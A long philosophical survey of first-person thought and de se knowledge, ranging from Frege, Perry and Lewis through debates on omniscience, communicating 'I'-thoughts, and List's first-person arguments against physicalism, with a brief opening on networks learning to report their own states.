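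Over ten training runs, the networks developed codes for reporting their states. With messages, the networks' accuracy about a partner's state rose from 33 per cent (chance) to 91 per cent. This alone doesn't show much about self-reference, since a fuel gauge also indicates the state of the car it is in.

In another test, Wu and Xiao fed each network's last message back to it, sometimes changing the symbol first. After a change, the network was 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. In networks trained on feedback from a different round of the game, changing the symbol had almost no effect.

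In another five runs, each network received its own last message and its partner's, unlabeled and in random order. Changing its own message made a network 24 points more likely to speak, while changing its partner's made it 7 points more likely. So the networks had learned to tell which message was their own.

These messages resemble the bee's dance. A symbol may indicate that the sender is in a certain state, but no part of it stands for the sender. The result supports Millikan's suspicion that a system can use information about itself without representing itself. It doesn't show whether the robot in the factory needs a term for itself, because neither network had to work out that a report about "network 2" was about itself.

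## Can anyone else know what I know when I know who I am?

When Edith tells the nurse "I'm cold", the nurse believes her. Edith knows that she herself is cold, and the nurse now knows that Edith is cold. Do they know the same thing, or does the nurse only know something that corresponds to what Edith knows? If the nurse's knowledge only corresponds to Edith's, nobody else could know everything Edith knows, however long they studied her.

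Frege raised the problem in *The Thought* (1918). Dr Gustav Lauben says "I was wounded", and some days later Leo Peter says "Dr Gustav Lauben was wounded". Rudolph Lingens hears both statements. (Perry later borrowed his name for the amnesiac in the library.) If the two sentences express one thought, Lingens should see at once that both men are talking about the same thing. But he may not know that the first speaker was Dr Lauben.

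Frege added that each of us is aware of himself in a "special and primitive way" that is available to no one else. When Dr Lauben thinks that he was wounded, he probably relies on this awareness, in which case only he can grasp his thought. To tell other people, he must use "I" in a sense they can grasp too, perhaps "he who is speaking to you now".

This fits badly with Frege's general view of thoughts. He often distinguished thoughts from ideas, which belong to one person's consciousness, by saying that several people can grasp the same thought. Evans replied on Frege's behalf that a thought only has to be objective. Even if just one person can grasp it, it can exist and be true whether or not that person ever thinks it.

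Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, objects that an "I"-thought can't exist without a thinker, because its thinker determines which thought it is. He also points out that Frege was tentative. Frege wrote "probably", and a little later asked again whether the two men had expressed the same thought, without answering.

Valente (2026), in *Asymmetries between ‘you’ and ‘I’*, sides with Evans. He imagines knowing that somebody was tired at noon on 3 January 2025, and realising in February that he was that person. What he discovered was surely true before he thought of it. Bermúdez answers that people discover facts, and that the fact here is just that Matheus Valente was tired at that time, which anybody could state. On this view, the "I"-thought is only how Valente discovered it. This explains the case well if there is no further fact that he himself was tired,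 but the case can't show that there isn't one.

### Could any being know everything?

If some knowledge is open to only one person, it is hard to see how any being could be omniscient. Norman Kretzmann's *Omniscience and Immutability* (1966), which Gel and Flynn revisit, argued that a God who never changes can't always know what time it is, because that would require knowing at noon that it is now noon, and an hour later that it is now one o'clock. Patrick Grim's *Against Omniscience* (1985) applied similar reasoning to "I".

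Torre (2006), in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, restates Grim's argument with a story about a pool party. Torre smells burning hair, then sees a reflection in the water of a man whose hair is on fire. When he realises that the man is himself, he jumps into the pool. The argument runs:

1. When I realise that my hair is on fire, I come to know something.
2. Nobody else can know what I then know.
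3. I am not omniscient.
4. If I know something that nobody else can know, and I am not omniscient, then no being is omniscient.
5. So no being is omniscient.

Grim (2000) takes the example "I am making a mess" from Perry. He argues in *The Being That Knew Too Much* that the closest anybody else can get is to know that Patrick Grim is making a mess, or to know it of him while pointing at him. Neither is what Grim knows when he thinks "I am making a mess", because he could know both without realising that he was the clumsy man in a fish-eye mirror. John Abbruzzese suggested that other people lack only Grim's embarrassment, and that feelings aren't knowledge. Grim answered that the argument works equally well when he has no feelings, as when he realises that he is the man in the purple tie.

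Most critics attack the second premise. On Perry's theory, God could know the same proposition as Grim, although not in the same belief state. Steven Boër and William Lycan reply similarly that the only difference is in how people use the words that express the knowledge. Grim objects that he plainly learned something when he recognised himself in the mirror. He adds that he was then ashamed of what he had learned, so it can't be just a way of knowing.

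But learning something doesn't always mean learning a new fact, as Hammurabi's case showed. The point about shame is no stronger, since Perry can treat shame as he treats belief. Grim would then be ashamed of a fact that bystanders also know, because of the way he thinks of it.

Another reply is that omniscience means knowing every true proposition, and that what Grim knows about himself isn't a proposition. But then Lewis's two gods would both be omniscient, although neither knows which god he is. A defender could also require an omniscient being to know who it is. It would still lack the belief that Grim expresses with "I am making a mess", but if it never makes a mess, that belief would be false for it. Torre thinks that any such reply weakens omniscience, because it allows a being to be omniscient even if someone else knows something it doesn't.

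Edward Wierenga used haecceities to try to make first-person knowledge available to everyone. On his account, Edith believes that she herself is cold if she believes a proposition that involves her own haecceity and being cold. Anyone else can believe the same proposition, but for them it isn't a first-person belief. Torre objects that the god on the tallest mountain, who knows every proposition, would then know that he himself is there. The god doesn't know this, because he can't tell that the haecceity in the proposition is his.

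Torre's answer uses Lewis's theory that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Torre knows that his own hair is on fire, and two other guests at the party might each be said to know what he knows. Susan's hair is also on fire, out of his sight, and she ascribes to herself the same property that he ascribes to himself. Sam sees Torre and ascribes the property to him. Grim had assumed that God would have to be like Susan. God would then have to believe truly that he himself was making a mess and, since people differ, ascribe contradictory properties to himself. But Susan doesn't know that Torre is on fire, so her kind of knowledge is a poor model for omniscience, and Torre thinks God should be like Sam instead.

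On Lewis's theory, it is logically impossible for anyone but Torre to have the same property in mind as Torre and also ascribe it to Torre, since that would require being identical with him. Torre concludes that omniscience can't require it. Nagasawa, in *Divine omniscience and knowledge de se*, reaches a similar result by treating knowledge as a kind of power. Being unable to do the impossible doesn't make an all-powerful being any less powerful.

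Grim could reply that if knowing everything is impossible, then nobody knows everything, which was his conclusion. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to define "omniscient". Whichever definition we choose, an ideal observer could know everything about Edith that she knows about herself, in the way that Sam knows about Torre, and still be unable to think of her as "I".

Linda Zagzebski makes a more ambitious proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omniscience. She suggests that God is "omnisubjective", meaning that he consciously grasps other beings' first-person perspectives with perfect accuracy and completeness. God might then know much that Sam doesn't, such as exactly how the burning feels. But if God took Edith's perspective to be his own, he would wrongly believe that he was lying in a hospital bed, and if he took it to be Edith's, he would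 still be thinking of her as somebody else.

### "My pants are on fire"

People tell each other about themselves all the time, but the simplest model of communication doesn't explain how. In that model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the package-delivery model, a speaker puts a belief into words and the hearer ends up with the same belief. This works for "The bridge is closed", but not for "My pants are on fire." If Andy said that to Mike and Mike adopted the same belief, Mike would look down at his own pants instead of getting water for Andy.

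Mike needs a different belief that matches Andy's, such as "The pants of the man talking to me are on fire." The same happens in the other direction. If somebody tells the amnesiac Lingens "You are Rudolf Lingens", Lingens comes to think "I am Rudolf Lingens", which the speaker never thought.

One group of theories explains the match by having the hearer adjust for his relation to the speaker. We can represent what Andy and Mike agree on with centered worlds that mark two people instead of one:

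{⟨*w*, *t*, ⟨*a*, *b*⟩⟩ : in *w* at *t*, *a* is addressing *b* and *a*'s pants are on fire}

Andy takes himself to be *a* and Mike takes himself to be *b*, so each can work out his own first-person belief. Both follow the same pattern, but each has to identify for himself which person he is.

On a second kind of theory, only a third-person belief passes between Andy and Mike, perhaps that Andy's pants are on fire. Andy connects this belief with "my pants", and Mike connects it with "the pants of the man I'm talking to". The theory requires every first-person belief to have a third-person stand-in, and the believer must be sure the two are equivalent. When Edith says "I'm cold" before she has learned her name, it is hard to say what the stand-in would be. Stalnaker concedes that his version needs haecceities, which not everybody accepts.

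A third kind of theory keeps the package-delivery model, in which the hearer receives exactly the speaker's belief, only for cases where it causes no problems. "It's getting hot in here" can work this way because the speaker and hearer are usually in the same room. That seems right, but it doesn't explain "I'm cold". The first kind of theory handles Edith's case best, since the nurse only has to know who is speaking to her.

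### Can "I" and "you" express one thought?

A different but matching belief sounds much like what Frege's remark about privacy would lead us to expect. In a set of papers in the journal *Theoria* (2026), Bermúdez, Valente and Víctor Verdejo disagree about whether we have to accept this.

Bermúdez defends the Symmetry Constraint, which says that an account of "I" must allow "I" and "you" to express the same thought in suitable contexts. Suppose Edith says "I have a scar", and the nurse, looking at the wrong thumb, says "You don't have a scar." The nurse seems to have denied exactly what Edith said. If they had expressed different thoughts, those thoughts would contradict each other only given a further premise linking them. Bermúdez also thinks that when the nurse learns of the scar from Edith, the nurse knows the very thing Edith told her.

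The shared thought can't come from the rules for the words, because "I" and "you" have different rules. Bermúdez proposes that understanding a particular use of "I" means being able to locate the person it refers to, by fitting a view from one place onto a map of the world that has no viewpoint. Edith and the nurse use this same ability when Edith says "I" and the nurse says "you" to her.

Verdejo (2026), in *Thoughts about oneself to share in context*, asks how this would work on the telephone, where the hearer may not know where the speaker is. The heiress in the trunk is an even harder case, because she doesn't know where she is herself. Bermúdez could say that she still has the ability but lacks the information to use it, though that makes it less clear how the ability explains her understanding.

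Valente denies that people need to share a thought to pass on knowledge. Suppose he tells Johannes on Monday that he is human, and again on Tuesday, but Johannes doesn't recognise him on Tuesday. Johannes understands him both times. Valente has expressed the same thought twice, but Johannes has two thoughts, because he could reasonably believe one and doubt the other, so at least one of them differs from Valente's. Perhaps passing on knowledge requires only that the speaker's and the hearer's thoughts correspond in the right way, as John McDowell suggested.

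Valente's main argument concerns action. He calls two people "confidants" if they are ideally rational, have told each other everything they believe and want, and have adjusted their attitudes accordingly. Whenever one of them would say "I am F", the other would say "You are F". Ann and Bill are confidants who have agreed that if a bear attacks one of them, the one attacked should curl up while the other runs for help. When a bear attacks Ann, she curls up and Bill runs for help.

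1. Ideally rational people who have all the same attitudes have the same reasons for acting.
2. Ann and Bill have different reasons.
3. If "I" and "you" can express the same thought, Ann and Bill have all the same attitudes.
4. So "I" and "you" can't express the same thought.

Bermúdez had earlier suggested classifying actions by their goals, and Ann and Bill share the goal of saving Ann. But Valente points out that their attitudes would then explain why they both try to save her, not why Ann does it by curling up.

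In his reply, Bermúdez rejects the first premise instead. He cites Aristotle's view that general beliefs and desires don't move anyone to act until perception connects them with the present situation. Ann sees the bear coming at her, while Bill sees it going for Ann. Perceptions are private, but they aren't thoughts, so Ann and Bill can share all their thoughts and still have different reasons.

This works for the bear, but Valente had already described a case designed to rule it out. Ann and Bill are in a sensory deprivation chamber, and both learn by telepathy that something terrible will happen unless Ann counts silently from 1 to 20 and Bill counts from 20 to 1. Nothing they perceive indicates which way either should count. Ann counts up because she knows that she is Ann. Bill also knows that she is Ann, and would say to her "You are Ann", which according to Bermúdez can express the same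 thought as her "I am Ann". So the difference in how they act must lie in how each of them has the thought.

A defender of sharing could accept this and say, with Perry, that Ann and Bill believe one thought in two ways. Valente answers that it would then be irrational for Bill to believe the thought in Ann's way, and that this is hardly different from saying her thought is private. The two sides may be using different standards for when two people have the same thought. We should treat Edith's and the nurse's thoughts as one if we want the nurse to deny exactly what Edith said, but we have to treat Ann's and Bill's as two if we want thoughts to explain why they count in opposite directions.

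The views also differ about what other people can capture. Bermúdez holds that every "I"-thought corresponds to a third-person thought about the same fact, so Edith's file could record every fact she knows about herself. On this view, the nurse can sometimes share Edith's thoughts too, and only things such as Edith's perceptions are hers alone. Valente holds that no one else can have some of Edith's thoughts, including those that move her to act. Other people can still single her out, and Bill can be quite sure that Ann will curl up.

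Valente's kind of privacy is also less mysterious than Frege's remark suggests. Valente applies the same reasoning to a woman who always claps when the villain dies in her favourite film. She claps only once her thought changes from "He will soon be dead" to "He is dead now". If "I"-thoughts are private to a person, "now"-thoughts are private to a moment, so at one o'clock Edith can no longer think what she thought at noon with "now". Her position in time prevents it, even though the thought was her own.

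### Thinking somebody else's "I"-thought

Verdejo agrees with Bermúdez that "I" and "you" can express the same thought, but explains it differently. He proposes that an "I"-thought is about its subject, who need not be its thinker, whereas we usually assume that it is about whoever thinks it. When the nurse tells Edith "You have a scar", she can be thinking Edith's "I"-thought, with Edith as its subject.

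Bermúdez objects that this leaves "subject" unexplained. Being the subject of an "I"-thought is the same as being the person its "I" refers to, so neither idea can explain the other. Verdejo offers some evidence for the proposal. If Edith thinks "I am cold" and the nurse tells her "You have a fever", Edith can conclude that somebody is cold and has a fever, apparently without a further premise that "I" and "you" refer to the same person. But she has to realise that the nurse is talking to her and not to the patient in the next bed, which looks a lot like that further premise.

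Verdejo also thinks that sharing conflicts with Frege's usual test for telling thoughts apart. By that test, two thoughts are different if somebody could rationally accept one and not the other. Suppose a philosopher sees a figure on a blurry television screen and doesn't realise that it is himself. He accepts "I am a professional philosopher" but rejects "You are a professional philosopher", said to the figure, so the test counts these as two thoughts.

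Bermúdez replies that the test applies only to particular utterances in a particular context, so it doesn't show that "I" and "you" express different thoughts in an ordinary conversation. Verdejo answers that if the test is confined in this way, we can no longer use it to determine which thoughts are different in general. For example, once Hammurabi learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, he can't rationally accept "Hesperus is bright" and reject "Phosphorus is bright", so his two thoughts would no longer count as different under the confined test.

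Verdejo therefore concludes that we should revise Frege's test, or perhaps give it up. This would also remove the difficulty about Johannes, who could then have the same thought on both days without knowing it. But the test is much of the reason to think that "I am making a mess" and "John Perry is making a mess" express different thoughts. Verdejo would distinguish them by the rules that determine whom they are about, which makes it more pressing to explain what a subject is.

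If that can be done, other people can think Edith's first-person thoughts, and she is unique only in being both their thinker and their subject. The nurse can think one of these thoughts by saying "you" to Edith at her bedside. The compilers of the file can refer to her and record that she has a scar, but they have agreed not to use "you".

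## Is there a fact that a complete third-person description leaves out?

The compilers who banned "I" and "you" from Edith's file may have left out only a few words, but Thomas Nagel thought that such a ban also leaves out a fact. In *Physicalism* (1965), he imagined describing the entire world without indexicals. The description would cover every object and every person, with all their memories, sensations and intentions, including Thomas Nagel and his thoughts. But he couldn't use it to say which of these people he was, so it would omit, in his words, "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

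Nagel meant "I am Thomas Nagel" to express the fact that he was the subject of these experiences and that this body was his. The same sentence could also tell a stranger that the man speaking was called Nagel, but that is a more ordinary fact, which the complete third-person description would already include.

Benj Hellie asks a related question, which he calls "vertiginous": of all people, why is this one me? Suppose Hellie has a pain in his right arm and the philosopher David Chalmers has one in his left. A complete list of who feels what includes both pains, but for Hellie only his own is "live".

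In the third person, the question becomes "Why does Hellie feel Hellie's pains?", which hardly needs an answer. Hellie thinks this version misses the point. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, is more cautious. Perhaps nothing explains why I have these experiences and not somebody else's, but List holds that my having them is still a fact, and that an account of the world should allow for it.

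### List's argument

Christian List aims the argument at physicalism, which he defines as the view that all facts supervene on the physical facts. In other words, no fact could have been different unless some physical fact had been different too. He borrows an illustration from Lewis, a picture of a triangle that an old printer has made out of dots. It couldn't have been a picture of a circle unless some of the dots had been elsewhere. Physicalists think that minds depend on physical facts as the triangle depends on the dots. List chose this definition because it is undemanding, so an argument that refutes it also refutes stricter versions. He argues:

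1. Some facts about experience are first-person facts.
2. Physical facts are third-person facts.
3. First-person facts don't supervene on third-person facts.
4. So some facts about experience don't supervene on the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

List supports the claim that physical facts are third-person by pointing out that scientists have long tried to describe the world independently of anyone's point of view. He allows a few exceptions, such as QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that gives the observer a central role, but they differ greatly from textbook physics.

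He uses Lewis's two gods to argue that first-person facts don't supervene on third-person ones. The third-person facts are the same for both gods, but "I am on the tallest mountain" is true for only one.

List's argument avoids a common objection to Frank Jackson's better-known argument against physicalism. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Physicalists can reply that the physical facts may determine what seeing red is like even if Mary couldn't work it out from them, just as water was H₂O long before anyone knew it. This reply doesn't apply to List's argument, which makes no claim about what anyone could work out.

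However, the story of the gods shows less about supervenience than List suggests. Supervenience fails only if the first-person facts could differ while the third-person facts stay the same. When we turn from one god to the other, we are only considering a different god, not describing a way things could have been different. Similarly, "this dot is black" may be true when I point at one dot and false when I point at another, but that doesn't mean the picture could have changed while every dot stayed the same.

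The gods are a counterexample only if "I am on the tallest mountain" states a fact about reality beyond the fact that a certain god is there. List comes close to saying this, since he thinks the failure of supervenience is hard to deny once we grant that there are first-person facts. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether there are such facts.

### Why dualism has the same problem

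Chalmers thinks physical properties aren't enough to account for consciousness. He proposes that scientists add phenomenal properties, which make an experience feel as it does, much as Maxwell and others added electromagnetic fields to Newtonian physics. His view is a modern form of dualism.

Suppose the compilers are persuaded and add an appendix to the file, listing every ache, taste and sensation of colour anybody has ever had, with the name of the person who had it. The appendix is still a third-person description. Edith could read in it that Edith Marlow had a headache at noon without learning that the headache was hers. An appendix on immaterial souls would not help either, as Nagel himself saw, because whatever kind of thing has the headache, he could still ask what makes that headache his. List concludes that the argument, if it works, refutes standard dualism along with physicalism.

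Critics of Jackson have similarly argued that Mary still wouldn't know what red looks like if she studied the complete science of "ectoplasm", a non-physical stuff that produces experiences. Howell (2009), in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, takes this to show that Mary's problem is having only a list of what exists, not that the list is missing an item. On Howell's view everything is physical, but a person must undergo some physical states to understand them fully, so no objective description can give a complete understanding of the world. Van Gulick, in *Consciousness, Subjective Facts, and Physicalism*, adds that the right sort of physicalist should expect facts of this kind.

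Physicalists can therefore agree with Nagel that objective science leaves something out, if that means only that science can't give us every kind of understanding. But this doesn't answer Hellie. Edith has had plenty of headaches and knows exactly what they are like, yet she couldn't tell from the appendix which of the people in it she was.

### Does the argument also work for "here"?

The usual reply to Christian List is that there are no first-person facts. When he says "I am seeing a ripe tomato", he states the same fact that anyone else would state by saying "Christian is seeing a ripe tomato". On Kaplan's theory, the two sentences have the same content. "I" gives Christian a special way of representing the fact, but no additional fact. We can call people who hold this view objectivists, because they think a single third-person account could state every fact.

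List answers with Chalmers's 1996 remark that "it is the world as I find it that needs explanation". He also quotes Giovanni Merlo, who says that if he wrote a book called *The World As I Found It*, Merlo would be its main character, and that a book that failed to mention how special Merlo was would be incomplete. An objectivist can agree that Merlo's book would revolve around Merlo and the nurse's around the nurse, and a third-person description can include both facts. Merlo makes the stronger claim that he really is special, not just in his own book, but an objectivist would expect every author to feel this way.

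Another worry about List's argument is that it also applies to the weather. It is a fact that it is raining here. A meteorologist's records contain no "here", and they are the same whichever town we are in. By the same reasoning, some facts about rain would not supervene on the facts in the records, and rain would not be entirely physical. Ismael's trees, which use "here" for wherever they are growing, could each make the same argument when it rains.

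The argument about rain is obviously flawed. It has the same form as List's, so his supporters need to explain why "I" is different.

Those who believe in first-person facts might say that "here" just means the place where I am. Given the first-person fact that I am in Newcastle, the records imply that it is raining here, so we don't need separate "here"-facts. This is a good way to keep the number of facts down, but it doesn't explain why nobody believes in "here"-facts to begin with, when the case for them looks just like the case for first-person facts.

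List himself is willing to accept that some indexical facts, such as the fact that it is now 2024, have nothing to do with anyone's experience. Many philosophers likewise believe that one moment is objectively present, and that a record of dates and events leaves out which one. But if the argument works for indexicals in general, we learn nothing specific about consciousness from it.

First-person facts may also be richer than facts about "here". Chalmers calls indexical facts "thin" compared with consciousness, since we could tell Mary exactly who and where she was and she still wouldn't know what red looked like. List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, agrees that a dot on a map can't capture a person's whole experience. But the argument now seems to rely on two different things. Facts about experience are plausible because pain feels a certain way, whereas the story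 of the gods concerns only which of them one is. The story gives no reason to think that a single kind of fact covers both how experience feels and who one is, so List needs another reason.

### Thank goodness I'm David

Builes collects eight arguments that one's own perspective is special in some way that no third-person account captures. Three of them are most relevant to Edith's file.

The first argument begins with ignorance like that of Lewis's gods. David Builes imagines that he has amnesia and is locked in a room in New York, while an exact duplicate is locked in a matching room in Australia. His ignorance alone doesn't prove that there is a further fact, but Builes adds a principle that some opponents of physicalism already accept: an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental truths could work out every other truth from them. On this principle, if Mary can't work out what red is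 like from physics, the fundamental truths must include more than physics. Likewise, if David can't work out that he is in New York, the fundamental truths must include first-person truths.

Chalmers accepts the principle but makes an exception for indexical truths. In 2012 he argued that we can explain why they are an exception. Even if every fundamental fact were objective, those facts would give us reason to expect indexical truths that people couldn't work out from them.

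Builes disagrees. From the objective facts we can work out that many people say "I exist" and that what they say is true. But this conclusion is about the word "I" and doesn't use it to refer to anybody. Builes thinks all the objective facts could hold, including the fact that David truly says "I exist", and I could still not exist. If so, an objective world gives us no reason to expect any first-person truths, let alone some that people can't work out.

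Whether this is right depends on who "I" refers to. If David is speaking, the objective facts include his existence, so if they all hold, the person he is talking about exists. But he can't deduce "I exist" from them by reasoning that would be valid for anybody. The nurse faced the same restriction when she read Edith's file, and it explains the gap without an extra fact.

Builes considers a version of this reply, on which the objective facts explain why it *seems* to people that there are further facts about themselves. He objects that a physicalist could say the same about consciousness, and Chalmers wouldn't accept it there. But the cases differ. When David says "I am in New York", the rule for "I" and David's location explain why he is right, not just why he feels sure. If Mary exclaims "So that's what red is like!", a description of her brain may explain the exclamation without explaining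 what makes it true. So Chalmers has a principled reason to treat the cases differently, although in 1996 he thought the indexical fact might have to be "taken as primitive".

A second argument, which Arthur Prior gave in 1959, concerns relief. A person who says "Thank goodness that's over" after something painful might have known all along the date and time at which the pain would end, so the timing can't be what he is glad about. Prior concluded that a description of events by date leaves out a fact, namely that the pain is now over.

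Builes adapts this to people. He imagines waking in a hospital with no memory and hearing over the intercom that the two patients, David and Bob, have both forgotten who they are. Bob will have a very painful operation at noon, and David won't. At noon he feels no pain and says, "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew that Bob would suffer, so it seems he must be glad about a further fact, that he is David.

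Philosophers such as Theodore Sider had used the parallel against Prior, arguing that if his reasoning worked, it would also prove that there are facts of this strange kind about people. Builes accepts both conclusions, but Lewis's theory lets us avoid both. On his account, David is glad to have the property of not being in an operation, which he ascribes to himself, and Bob is dismayed to have the opposite property. They can react in opposite ways to the same events because they occupy different positions in them. Everything happened as the intercom announced, and David's relief came from finding out which patient he was.

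Builes's third argument is harder to answer. It develops Adams's story about someone living on one of two matching planets, one of which is about to vanish. If nobody lives on either planet, we may doubt, as qualitativists do, that there are two possibilities for which one vanishes. But suppose you live on one planet and your exact twin lives on the other. Now there seem to be two possibilities, because in one you survive and in the other you die, and you care a great deal which it will be.

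This is awkward for philosophers who think that any two possibilities must differ in some quality. First-person facts would supply that difference. After one planet vanishes, either experiences of the special kind that only I have still exist, or they don't.

A believer in non-qualitative haecceities doesn't need first-person facts here, because she already counts two possibilities, with or without inhabitants. Lewis would say there is one possible course of events with two people in it, each of whom hopes to be the survivor. Builes rejects this because it seems to him that there are two ways for the world to turn out, not just two positions you might occupy. It does seem that way, but "one planet, with one person on it" would fully describe what the universe contains afterwards in both cases. The example is therefore good evidence for first-person facts only if we reject haecceities and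 find Lewis's account of hope unconvincing.

### Four claims that can't all be true

If there are first-person facts, it is surprisingly difficult to say where they belong. List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, sets out four claims, each of which looks reasonable:

- **First-person realism:** for every conscious subject, there are first-person facts.
- **Non-solipsism:** there is more than one conscious subject.
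- **Non-fragmentation:** all the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- **One world:** reality consists of a single world.

Suppose Edith is cold and the nurse is not. If there are first-person facts for both of them, one fact is that I am cold and another is that I am not cold. These can't both be true from any single point of view. "Edith is cold" and "The nurse is not cold" are compatible, but they are third-person facts, and a first-person realist says there are others. So either one world contains facts that conflict, or Edith's facts and the nurse's belong to different worlds. List shows that we can consistently keep any three of the claims if we give up the fourth.

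A reviewer of the paper objected that we can be realists about something and still think it is reducible. We can believe in chairs, for example, and also believe that facts about chairs reduce to facts about smaller things. Perhaps the fact that I am cold reduces in the same way to the fact that Edith is cold, and there is no conflict. List replies that a first-person fact can't reduce to a third-person fact, because the first-person fact holds from one standpoint and not from another, while the third-person fact holds from all of them.

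Given how List defines first-person facts, this is correct. But it makes first-person realism a much stronger claim than it first appeared. He supported it by pointing out that experience always has a first-person character, which hardly anyone denies. An objectivist can agree that every pain is somebody's pain and that its owner has a special way of thinking about it, and still deny that any facts hold only from the owner's standpoint.

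Most philosophers do give up first-person realism, including the dualists who follow Chalmers. Those who want to keep it have to revise something else.

### Is one person special?

Caspar Hare's theory, egocentric presentism, is probably the most startling. According to Hare, only the things that I am directly aware of have a property he calls being present. If a man and I are both in pain, "Mine is present and his is absent," rather than each pain being present to the person who has it. Hare finds it amazing that creatures lived and died for millions of years without any present experiences, until an unexceptional one called Caspar Hare came along and there suddenly were some.

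List reads this as giving up the claim that there is more than one conscious subject. On that reading, other people behave as if they were in pain, but their experiences are never present. Builes is more sympathetic and argues that views of this sort don't imply that other people are zombies, since from their points of view their own experiences are still the special ones.

Merlo develops this idea by writing the special states in capital letters. On this view, I am the only person who has PAIN. Other people have pain in the ordinary sense, which means that they have PAIN from their own points of view. I am also special only from my own point of view. List isn't sure which of the four claims Merlo would reject. Merlo suggests that reality, at the most fundamental level, may include more than the facts, and that all points of view may be equal at that level, although the facts are oriented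 towards one of them.

It seems a remarkable coincidence that the special person is me. Builes answers that we don't worry about similar coincidences elsewhere. Most people think that one possible world is actual and the others are not, and they don't ask why it is this one. The comparison helps up to a point, but people in merely possible worlds don't exist, so they can't disagree with us about which world is actual. The nurse next to Edith's bed does exist, and she has exactly as much reason as Edith to think that she is the special one.

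### Standpoints, fragments and worlds

Kit Fine, who described first-person realism in 2005 without endorsing it, thought it "metaphysically preposterous" that one person's standpoint should be the standpoint of reality. He recommended that anyone who accepts first-person facts give up the idea that all facts fit together. Reality would then consist of fragments. The facts in Edith's fragment would be consistent with one another, as would those in the nurse's, but the fragments would not form a consistent whole. Calosi, Iaquinto and Loss (2025), in *Fragmentalism*, call the general view that reality includes first-person facts "perspectival realism". Fragmentation has a serious drawback, because standard logic and probability theory assume that the facts of a world are consistent.

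Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, tries to make such facts less mysterious by comparing subjects with times. A sunflower is straight at one time and bent later. Lipman says that while it is straight, it is simply straight, and it is a further fact that it is straight at that time. He proposes that subjects are "standpoints" in the same way. Some facts hold relative to Edith and not relative to the nurse, and Edith's being in a conscious state consists at least partly in such a fact holding relative to her. Lipman thinks the world itself is different relative to each of them, not just that they experience the same world differently. A stone isn't a standpoint, because nothing holds relative to it.

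Lipman also uses this to explain what it is to put yourself in someone else's shoes. When the nurse thinks about how things are for Edith, she is describing how things really are from Edith's standpoint, not imagining a situation that might not exist. Her description can be right or wrong. But she keeps it separate from her own beliefs, so she doesn't reach for a blanket to warm herself.

This is an attractive account of empathy, though an objectivist could adopt most of it and say that the nurse represents Edith's experiences in an unusual way. The comparison with time is less convincing. Many philosophers think the sunflower is straight at a certain time, and deny any further fact that it is simply straight. Even those who accept this further fact can say that it stops holding before the sunflower bends. But Edith is cold at the same moment that the nurse is warm, which is why there is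 a conflict to resolve.

List prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. He represents each subject's world as a pair

⟨ω, π⟩

in which ω contains all the third-person facts and π is a "locus of subjectivity", whatever it takes to fix everything about that subject's experience. This is a centered world with a much richer center than a mark on a map. Edith's world and the nurse's have the same ω, so every line of the file is true in both. They differ in π, so "I am cold" is true in one and false in the other. Just as Lewis believed that all possible worlds are real, List proposes that all these subjective worlds are real, although only one is present for each subject.

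List's theory has no contradictions within a world and gives no subject a special status. But it requires as many worlds as there are conscious subjects, and no world includes both what Edith feels and what the nurse feels as first-person facts. List says he prefers the theory only tentatively and admits that it is counterintuitive.

### A library in place of a book

In April 2026, DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, reduced the choice to three claims. We can accept any two of these together, but not all three:

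- There are first-person facts for every conscious subject.
- There is more than one conscious subject.
- Objectivism is true.

They define objectivism as a set of claims, including that there is one world, that its facts fit together, and that these facts are absolute, meaning that they hold without being relative to anything. "Carbon dioxide contains two oxygen atoms" states an absolute fact, but "Carbon dioxide contains more oxygen atoms" doesn't until we add "than carbon monoxide". List's earlier version assumed that first-person facts were absolute. Once this assumption is explicit, we have the option of saying instead that "I am cold" holds relative to Edith but not relative to the nurse.

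John DeBrota and List compare objectivism to the idea that somebody could, in principle, write a single book containing every fact about the world. Each way of giving up objectivism replaces it with something else:

| What we give up | What replaces the book |
|---|---|
| Facts are absolute | A look-up table of what holds relative to whom |
| Facts fit together | A postmodern novel that contradicts itself |
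| There is one world | A library, with one book for each subject |

The look-up table is the least drastic change, but DeBrota and List doubt that it keeps first-person facts at all. The nurse can agree that "I am cold" is true relative to Edith, so this is a third-person fact. A table of such facts would cover everyone but leave open which of them I am. Fine objected instead that the facts would have to be relative to a self outside the world, an idea he found "barely intelligible".

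DeBrota and List acknowledge that giving up objectivism just to make room for consciousness might look ad hoc, so they argue that quantum mechanics gives us reason to question it too. They start from a theorem John Bell proved in 1964, which implies that if quantum mechanics makes correct predictions, we can't keep all of these assumptions: that measurements far apart don't depend on each other in certain ways, that experimenters' choices are independent of what they measure, and that the results are objective facts. If we keep the first two, we have to revise the third, and the options are the same three as for consciousness.

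The parallel is less of a problem for objectivists than it might seem. Several well-known interpretations of quantum mechanics keep facts objective while letting distant measurements depend on each other. In the best-developed interpretation that makes facts relative, they can be relative to any physical system, including a stone. Such facts wouldn't give us a reason to believe in facts that hold only for conscious subjects.

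The library is also open to the objection that DeBrota and List raise against the look-up table. A librarian could compile a catalogue that lists one book centered on Edith, another centered on the nurse, and so on for everybody. The catalogue would be a third-person description, and Edith couldn't learn from it which book was hers. DeBrota and List could reply that Edith's own book contains the sentence "I am Edith", with no "relative to" attached. But a defender of the table could say that Edith, from her own perspective, doesn't need to attach "relative to" either.

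Builes credits Merlo with a similar worry, that first-person facts can't explain why I seem special if I am special in one fragment or world and each other person is special in another. Hare's theory avoids this, but only by denying that the nurse's experiences are present in the way Edith's are. If we treat Edith and the nurse as equals, we can describe both perspectives in the third person, and Nagel could again ask which of the people in that description he was.

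## Can an agent contain a complete description of itself?

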